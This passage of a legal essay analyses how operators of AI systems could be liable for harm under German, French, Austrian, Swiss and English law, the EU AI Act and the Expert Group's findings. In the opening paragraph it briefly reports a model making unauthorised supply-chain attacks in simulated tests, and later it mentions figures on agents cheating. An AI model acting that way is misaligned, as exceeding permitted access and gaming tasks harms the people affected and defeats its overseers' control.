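A new model may well be better overall and still be worse at something important. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that the model made unauthorised attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models in simulated tests with its cyber safeguards switched off. Newer releases were also not always more accurate among the models in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*.

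Under the European Parliament's 2020 draft, an operator who had installed every update would have been presumed careful in maintenance. That presumption suits security patches, where delay is usually the greater danger, but it fits new models less well. A careful operator repeats the original trial before letting a new model handle real cases, and keeps the old version available in the meantime. This takes little work if the firm has kept its test cases.

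A firm that has tested an AI system also has to know when the system changes. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) describes a study that used models through a third-party website. The website did not show the models' exact version or settings and could change them without notice, so nobody can repeat the study exactly. A firm in the same position cannot tell whether its trial results still apply. Careful selection therefore includes choosing a supplier that identifies versions and announces changes. Htin proposes that developers have a duty, borrowed from American medical-device regulation, to specify in advance what they plan to change and how they will test it. A large customer could also ask for this in the contract.

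### Article 26 of the AI Act

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to take some of these precautions. The EU has postponed its starting date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The listed uses include assessing risk and setting prices for life and health insurance, but not settling claims for lost luggage.

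The article is most detailed on monitoring. Deployers must monitor the system on the basis of its instructions for use, suspend it and inform the provider if it may present a serious risk, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months if they control them. They must also assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This oversight duty is close to the old duty to select and instruct staff, applied here to the people who supervise the AI system.

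Article 26 addresses instruction of the system by requiring deployers to follow the instructions for use and, where they control the input data, to ensure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. It covers maintenance only indirectly, because the provider's instructions have to include it. It does not tell a business which system to choose, so a deployer could comply with every paragraph while using a system that a short trial would have ruled out. National fault law therefore has to cover the choice of system.

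Mayrhofer expects the Act to be important in deciding what counts as fault, but notes that many of its terms are open to interpretation. For example, high-risk systems must allow people to oversee them "effectively", and the evidence about physicians suggests that merely approving each output may not be effective oversight.

### When a precaution is worth its cost

Mayrhofer starts from economics to decide which possible measures are reasonable. Under a formula that the American judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947, a person is negligent if they omit a precaution whose burden (B) is smaller than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the magnitude of that harm (L), or B < P × L. The formula is controversial, and Mayrhofer accepts that social considerations may have to supplement it. But courts tend to reason in a similar way without citing it.

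Suppose a firm handles 10,000 claims a year, and each error costs a customer €400. Its current system gets 2% of claims wrong. A better one gets 0.5% wrong and costs €30,000 more a year. The firm could also pay a reviewer €25,000 a year, who would catch 60% of whatever errors remain.

| Precaution | Yearly cost | Errors left | Harm to customers | Cost plus harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | €0 | 200 | €80,000 | €80,000 |
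| Reviewer only | €25,000 | 80 | €32,000 | €57,000 |
| Better system only | €30,000 | 50 | €20,000 | €50,000 |
| Both | €55,000 | 20 | €8,000 | €63,000 |

The better system costs €30,000 and prevents €60,000 of harm, so care requires the firm to choose it. Once the firm has it, adding a reviewer would cost €25,000 and prevent only another €12,000 of harm, so on this calculation the firm does not need one. A firm that kept the old system and hired a reviewer would still be careless. The reviewer would be worth the money there, but the better system would have prevented €12,000 more harm for an extra €5,000.

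The reviewer's 60% catch rate also overstates the benefit of review, because someone who reads 10,000 decisions will sometimes overrule the system when it was right. If that happened in only 0.3% of the 9,950 correct decisions, the reviewer would cause about as many errors as they caught. Checking only a selection of decisions is more promising. If the system marked 1,000 claims as doubtful and these contained 40 of the 50 errors, the reviewer might catch 24 of them for about €2,500. That would prevent €9,600 of harm, so careful supervision would require this check.

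A firm with only 500 claims a year could keep the old system, because the better one would prevent €3,000 of harm for the same €30,000. Mayrhofer would in any case demand less of small firms and more of wealthy market leaders. This disadvantages the small firm's customers, who face four times the risk of an error and get no compensation for errors if the firm has taken all reasonable care.

The answer changes if errors can injure people. The reviewer becomes worthwhile once the average error does more than about €833 of harm. Suppose the claims are requests for urgent treatment, and one error in 100 leads to an injury that costs €100,000. The average harm per error rises from €400 to €1,400, and the reviewer now prevents €42,000 of harm for €25,000. The Swiss manhole case suggests that a court would probably also consider more than this calculation. In Germany the legal basis would change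 too, because § 823(1) protects life, body and property but does not cover purely financial loss. A customer whose only loss was €400 would normally have to sue under a contract, where careful selection is no defence.

### What courts have said about checking

Decisions on whether a firm checked its AI system's output carefully enough are still rare. The Regional Court of Kiel ruled on a related case in February 2024. A business information portal that used software to process notices from public registers had wrongly announced that a company was about to be struck off for lack of assets. The portal argued that the process was automated, with no person involved. The court held the portal responsible because it had deliberately chosen to use the software, and ordered it to stop publishing the claim. German law does not require fault for such an order, so the court did not have to decide how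 much checking would have been enough.

A Canadian tribunal did apply a standard of care in the same month, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. The airline's chatbot had told a bereaved passenger that he could apply for a reduced fare after travelling, which contradicted another page of the airline's website. The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate, and awarded him about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. The tribunal did not specify what the airline should have done. But comparing the chatbot's answers with the airline's published rules would have been easy and cheap, and a German court applying Mayrhofer's test would probably expect at least that much.

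## Whether an AI system can be treated like an employee in liability law

A firm can test its AI system, train its reviewers and repeat the tests after every update, and the system may still injure someone. If liability depends on fault, the victim may have nobody to sue. Finding 18 of the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies addresses this case by recommending that an operator who uses autonomous technology much as it would use human auxiliaries should be liable to the same extent as a principal is for such auxiliaries under national law.

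The group called the underlying principle functional equivalence: a victim should not be worse off because a machine did a job that an employee would otherwise have done. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A principal is liable for harm that its auxiliaries do while carrying out its tasks.
2. An AI system can do the same tasks for the principal's benefit, and no difference between it and an employee justifies treating the victim differently.
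3. Courts can tell when an AI system has done a task badly enough to count as misconduct.
4. So an operator should be liable for its AI system to the same extent as for an employee.

The Expert Group found the policy argument "quite convincing". But the extent of principals' liability varies across Europe, so the effect of the conclusion depends on the country.

### An AI crane operator in Germany and France

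Suppose an AI system runs the crane, and the load again swings over the pavement and hits the woman walking past. § 831 of the German Civil Code applies to "another person", so a court would have to extend it by analogy. The German law professor Gerhard Wagner argued in 2020 that an AI system fits the role of auxiliary even better than a person does. This is less odd than it sounds, because an auxiliary is someone who depends on the principal's instructions, and software has no life outside the job. (Gray Swan's figures on cheating suggest that some agents are not especially obedient, but neither are some employees.)

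Wagner also thought that § 831 would rarely help victims of AI, because operators could easily clear themselves. The crane company would show that it bought a well-tested system, installed the updates and had somebody watch the lifts. It cannot inspect the model's reasoning as a foreman can question a worker, and a court would be unlikely to expect it to. The woman would then be worse off than if a man had been operating the crane, because she could have sued him. She could now only sue the system's producer, and would have to prove that the system was defective.

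German courts could respond by applying the duty to organise a business safely, and Swiss courts by applying the similar duty from the manhole case. This works well for cranes, because a barrier protects people from a software error as well as from an inattentive operator. It works less well for a system that reads scans, because there is no equivalent of a barrier.

The company has these duties whether or not the system is classified as an auxiliary, and the victim generally has to prove the breach. Applying § 831 would add a presumption of fault, which would help the woman, but only modestly if Wagner is right about how easily operators could rebut it.

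In France she probably doesn't need finding 18, although it seems to give her much more there because the company would be liable for an employee however careful it had been. Article 1242 of the French code also makes people liable for things in their keeping, and the Expert Group notes that this liability is not limited to any particular object or risk. A crane is a thing, so she could sue the company as its keeper without asking whether software can commit a wrong.

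The result is stranger in Austria, where the injured person would have to prove that the auxiliary was unfit. If the software fails whenever the sun is low, that looks more like unfitness than a single lapse, even if it has caused only one accident so far.

Finding 18 would therefore matter most in countries that make employers pay regardless of their own care but have no general liability for things.

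### The promise in a contract

Illustration 12 in the Expert Group's report concerns a hospital with an AI-driven surgical robot. The hospital has complied with every duty of care, but the robot malfunctions in an unforeseeable way and harms a patient. According to the Expert Group, the hospital should be liable "in any case" under finding 18. In Germany, however, § 831 would release the hospital, because it exempts a principal that has taken every possible care. The patient would have to rely on § 278, a contract rule that has no such defence.

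Hacker, in *Verhaltens- und Wissenszurechnung beim Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz*, concentrates on contracts because of the known weaknesses of § 831. In his example, a cleaning company sends a robot to a customer's flat, where a €500 vase stands on a table with a base shaped like a tree. The robot's neural network mistakes the table for a tree further away, so the robot bumps into it and the vase breaks. If a human cleaner had carelessly knocked the vase over, the company would have to pay. But the company could not have foreseen the robot's error, and § 278 covers the fault of "persons".

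Lohmann and Preßler, in *Die Rechtsfigur des Erfüllungsgehilfen im digitalen Zeitalter*, accept that a robot is not a person in this sense, because the German code ties that status to the capacity to have rights and duties. They would still apply by analogy § 278 and its Swiss counterpart, article 101 of the Code of Obligations. Otherwise a company that promised to clean a flat would owe only careful organisation of the cleaning, which the German legislature had reserved for § 831. The customer also faces the same risk whether the company uses a person or a robot, since the customer did not choose the helper and cannot control it.

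Their article answers several objections:

- **Legislatures knew about machines and made contracting parties liable only for persons.** A leading Swiss commentary therefore sees a gap in the law only for technology that the legislature could not have imagined, such as self-learning algorithms. Lohmann and Preßler reply that simple machines were aids and never took over a task, so nobody had reason to consider them as helpers.
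- **The analogy would give robots legal capacity by the back door.** They answer that the robot would acquire no rights or debts. § 278 exists to keep the customer's existing debtor liable, and not to provide a second one.
- **A machine cannot be at fault.** On their reading, § 278 never strictly concerned the helper's own fault, because the contract binds the company and not the cleaner. A court compares what the helper did with the care the company promised. If a care robot leaves a nursing-home resident alone for a moment and she falls, the issue is whether the home owed her constant attention.

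The last reply is the most useful because it gives courts a standard for judging a machine. It also fits large organisations better than the traditional test of whether the principal would have been at fault if it had acted in the helper's place. Lohmann and Preßler cite Tröger's observation that the traditional test suits a farrier whose journeyman shoes a horse, but hardly a municipal hospital operator whose surgeons transplant a heart.

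None of this helps the woman on the pavement, who has no contract with the company.

### Differences between AI systems and employees

Unlike an employee, an AI system cannot be sued or made more careful by the prospect of liability. But victims mostly sue employers because employees cannot pay, and the usual modern reasons for making employers liable, such as their ability to insure, also apply to AI. If anything, the operator's liability is more important because there is no second defendant. The Expert Group saw no need to give AI systems legal personality, since existing people or companies can be liable for the harm.

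A bigger difference is that copies of a system can share an error. Suppose a firm has 200 cranes, each with a human operator who has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a serious accident in a given year. The firm can expect about one accident every five years. If the same software runs every crane instead, and each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw that causes a serious accident on all of them, the average number of accidents is the same. But they happen 200 at a time, and the firm may go bankrupt before it has paid ten of the victims.

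In that case, an operator's liability is worth little to victims unless someone insures it. The Expert Group considered compulsory insurance more suitable when the potential harm is more severe and the operator is less able to pay. Shared errors are therefore a reason to add insurance to employers' liability, and don't show that operators should owe less.

The provider's continuing control over the model is harder to fit into the comparison with an employee. An employer can retrain or dismiss a bad crane operator. A company using an AI system can switch it off, but only the provider can correct the model. The employer in finding 18 therefore effectively has an employee whose training the provider still directs.

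### Whether liability should follow control

Wagner's general rule is that liability should follow control. As systems become more autonomous, users control less of what they do and manufacturers control more, so liability should move towards manufacturers. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert panel chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, similarly considers developers more likely to be liable the more a system can do without human input, according to Out-Law's *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*.

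The operator of a fully autonomous system still decides when to use it. Suppose a clinic can have either a doctor or an AI system read its scans, and half of the scans are unusual. The invented figures below are averages per scan.

| | Doctor | AI, routine scan | AI, unusual scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of reading | €100 | €50 | €50 |
| Harm to patients | €20 | €10 | €110 |
| Total | €120 | €60 | €160 |

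The best arrangement is to use AI for routine scans and a doctor for unusual ones. If the clinic is liable for its doctors but nobody is liable for the AI, a scan costs the clinic €120 with a doctor and €50 with AI, so it uses AI for everything. If only the provider is liable, it adds the average harm of €60 to its price. AI then costs the clinic €110 per scan, so the clinic still uses it for everything, although using a doctor for an unusual scan would reduce the total cost, including harm, by €40. The clinic will send unusual scans to a doctor only if it has to pay for the AI's mistakes itself.

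A court could also find it careless to use AI on unusual scans, but it would need to know which scans were unusual and how the system performed on them. In *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), the economist Steven Shavell showed why fault liability tends to leave this sort of gap. People liable only for carelessness do risky things too often, because they don't pay for the harm they cause despite taking care.

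Wagner's rule still reflects a fact the table leaves out, which is that the clinic cannot retrain the model to read unusual scans better, while the provider perhaps could. It therefore seems best to let the patient sue the clinic and let the clinic recover part of the money from the provider. If the clinic recovered everything, it would again have no reason to send the unusual scans to a doctor. The split is difficult to get right, and a small clinic may have little chance against a large provider's lawyers, but a patient would be even less able to argue with the provider about model training.

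### How badly a machine has to perform

In many countries, a principal is liable only if the auxiliary misbehaved. The Expert Group discussed at length what it could mean for a machine to misbehave but did not reach a final conclusion. It adopted the answer it found most convincing as finding 19, under which a court should mainly judge the machine by the standard for human auxiliaries. Once technology outperforms people at preventing harm, the court should instead judge it against the performance of comparable technology that the operator could be expected to use.

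Illustration 13 applies this to the surgical robot. Suppose a surgeon would make a 4 cm cut, the best robot on the market would make a 2 cm cut, and the hospital's robot makes an 8 cm cut. The hospital's robot clearly falls short of the human standard. Under finding 18, the hospital is liable wherever it would have been liable for a surgeon who did the same.

If the hospital's robot makes a 3 cm cut, it has done better than a surgeon but worse than the best robot. The group likens the question of whether the hospital should have bought a better robot to whether it should have bought a better X-ray machine or employed extra doctors. That question concerns the hospital's own care. If it should have bought the 2 cm robot, it is already at fault in selection under finding 16, and the patient doesn't need to rely on finding 18. If the better robot came out last month at ten times the price, a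 3 cm cut is not misconduct and the patient gets no compensation. In such cases, liability for the machine as an auxiliary adds very little to the duty to choose well.

The employee analogy adds more when a generally safe robot makes a mistake. Suppose surgeons mistakenly make an 8 cm cut in one of every 1,000 operations, and a robot does so in one of every 10,000. Wagner would judge the robot by its overall performance, not by the single accident. It would pass that standard because it makes the mistake a tenth as often as surgeons, unless a better system was available.

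This makes sense for a manufacturer, which designs one system for all patients and cannot repair a single operation in isolation. It fits badly with functional equivalence. A surgeon with a spotless twenty-year record is still liable for one careless cut, and the patient would receive compensation from the surgeon's employer, but would lose it if a robot had made the cut. Judging each cut separately need not discourage the use of safer machines, a risk that worried the Expert Group, because over 10,000 operations the hospital would face about ten such claims with surgeons and one with the robot.

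### The English answer

In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. It does not bind the courts but will probably influence them. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the statement rejects vicarious liability for AI systems. A party can be vicariously liable only for another legal person who is itself liable, and an AI system is not a legal person. An employer can still be vicariously liable for an employee who negligently misuses AI.

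So finding 18, as written, would not hold in English law. Some victims would still get much the same result through non-delegable duties, which a person cannot discharge merely by giving the task to someone else. Mishcon de Reya gives the examples of an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work and a hospital's duty to treat its patients safely. Anyone who owes such a duty is likely to be liable if AI causes the harm they had to prevent, even if they were not negligent in allowing its use. This would apply to the hospital in Illustration 12.

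*You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) reports the taskforce's example of an NHS trust that buys a diagnostic tool from an outside developer. The trust cannot escape liability to a patient by blaming a defect on the developer, because diagnosis is part of the care it has undertaken to provide. Mandagere also lists work on the highway that endangers road users as carrying a non-delegable duty. The woman hit by the crane might therefore have a claim in England without proving that the company chose its system badly, though much would depend on whether lifting over a pavement counts as such work.

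Other victims have to show negligence. Common-law courts have long held employers liable for carelessly hiring an unsuitable worker, which American lawyers call negligent hiring. This is close to *culpa in eligendo*, and since the fault is the employer's, the worker's legal status matters less. Victims of AI can bring a similar claim. Mandagere explains that a court will often have to ask which system the defendant deployed and tested, whether the defendant took reasonable steps to select a model, and whether it was reasonable to use AI at all. The taskforce thinks professionals may also be negligent if they fail to use AI. But a negligence claim may fail if even a reasonable programmer would have found the failure hard to predict, and the Expert Group wanted finding 18 for this kind of accident.

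### Animals, slaves and strict liability

An animal resembles an AI system in some ways that an employee does not. It acts on its own, nobody can sue it, and its keeper chooses and trains it. According to the Expert Group, European countries also disagree about liability for animals, with some making the keeper liable regardless of fault and others presuming fault. In Germany the comparison would change little for businesses, whose systems would resemble a farmer's working horse, but the owner of a household robot might be strictly liable, like the owner of a pet dog.

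The Expert Group also mentions Roman liability for slaves, whom the law treated as property. This example shows that a legal system can hold one person liable for the act of another whom it does not recognise as a person. It is a poor model for AI systems, however, because slaves were human beings who could understand what they were doing. A Roman master could also hand over the slave to the victim, whereas a victim would gain almost nothing from receiving one copy of a computer program.

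Beckers and Teubner (2023), in *Responsibility for Algorithmic Misconduct*, keep the comparison with agents but limit it to AI systems that act as individual assistants. One of their cases is the Hong Kong investor Samathur Li Kin-kan, who sued an investment broker for $23 million over K1, a supercomputer that was supposed to predict US stock futures from the mood of investors online. K1 lost more than $20 million on a single day in February 2018. Beckers and Teubner note that under current law the investor bears such a loss if everyone involved has done their duty. They would make the user or operator liable for the risk of delegating decisions to a machine.

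They propose other rules where no single system can be held responsible. If journalists and software sift leaked documents together and wrongly accuse a company, nobody may be able to tell whose error it was, so liability would fall on the network of people and firms behind the investigation. If many trading algorithms react to one another and crash a market, an industry fund would pay. Separate rules fit the facts better than a single rule, but it is uncertain where one ends and another begins. A doctor who approves an AI system's diagnoses could be the system's principal or part of a team with it, and the experiments on human review suggest that even the doctor may not know how much of the decision was their own.

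Andrea Bertolini's study for the European Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2025), instead favours strict liability for high-risk systems, with a single responsible operator. Beckers and Teubner object to strict liability as a general rule because programmers, producers or others may have created the risk, but an operator could raise the same objection to their own rule for assistants. For the crane, Bertolini's solution is simpler than finding 18, because the woman would have the same claim in Berlin as in Paris and nobody would need to decide whether the software had misbehaved.

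Strict liability is harder to apply to surgical robots because every operation leaves a cut. If a robot makes a 3 cm incision, the patient cannot claim for the whole scar, so someone must still decide how long the incision should have been.
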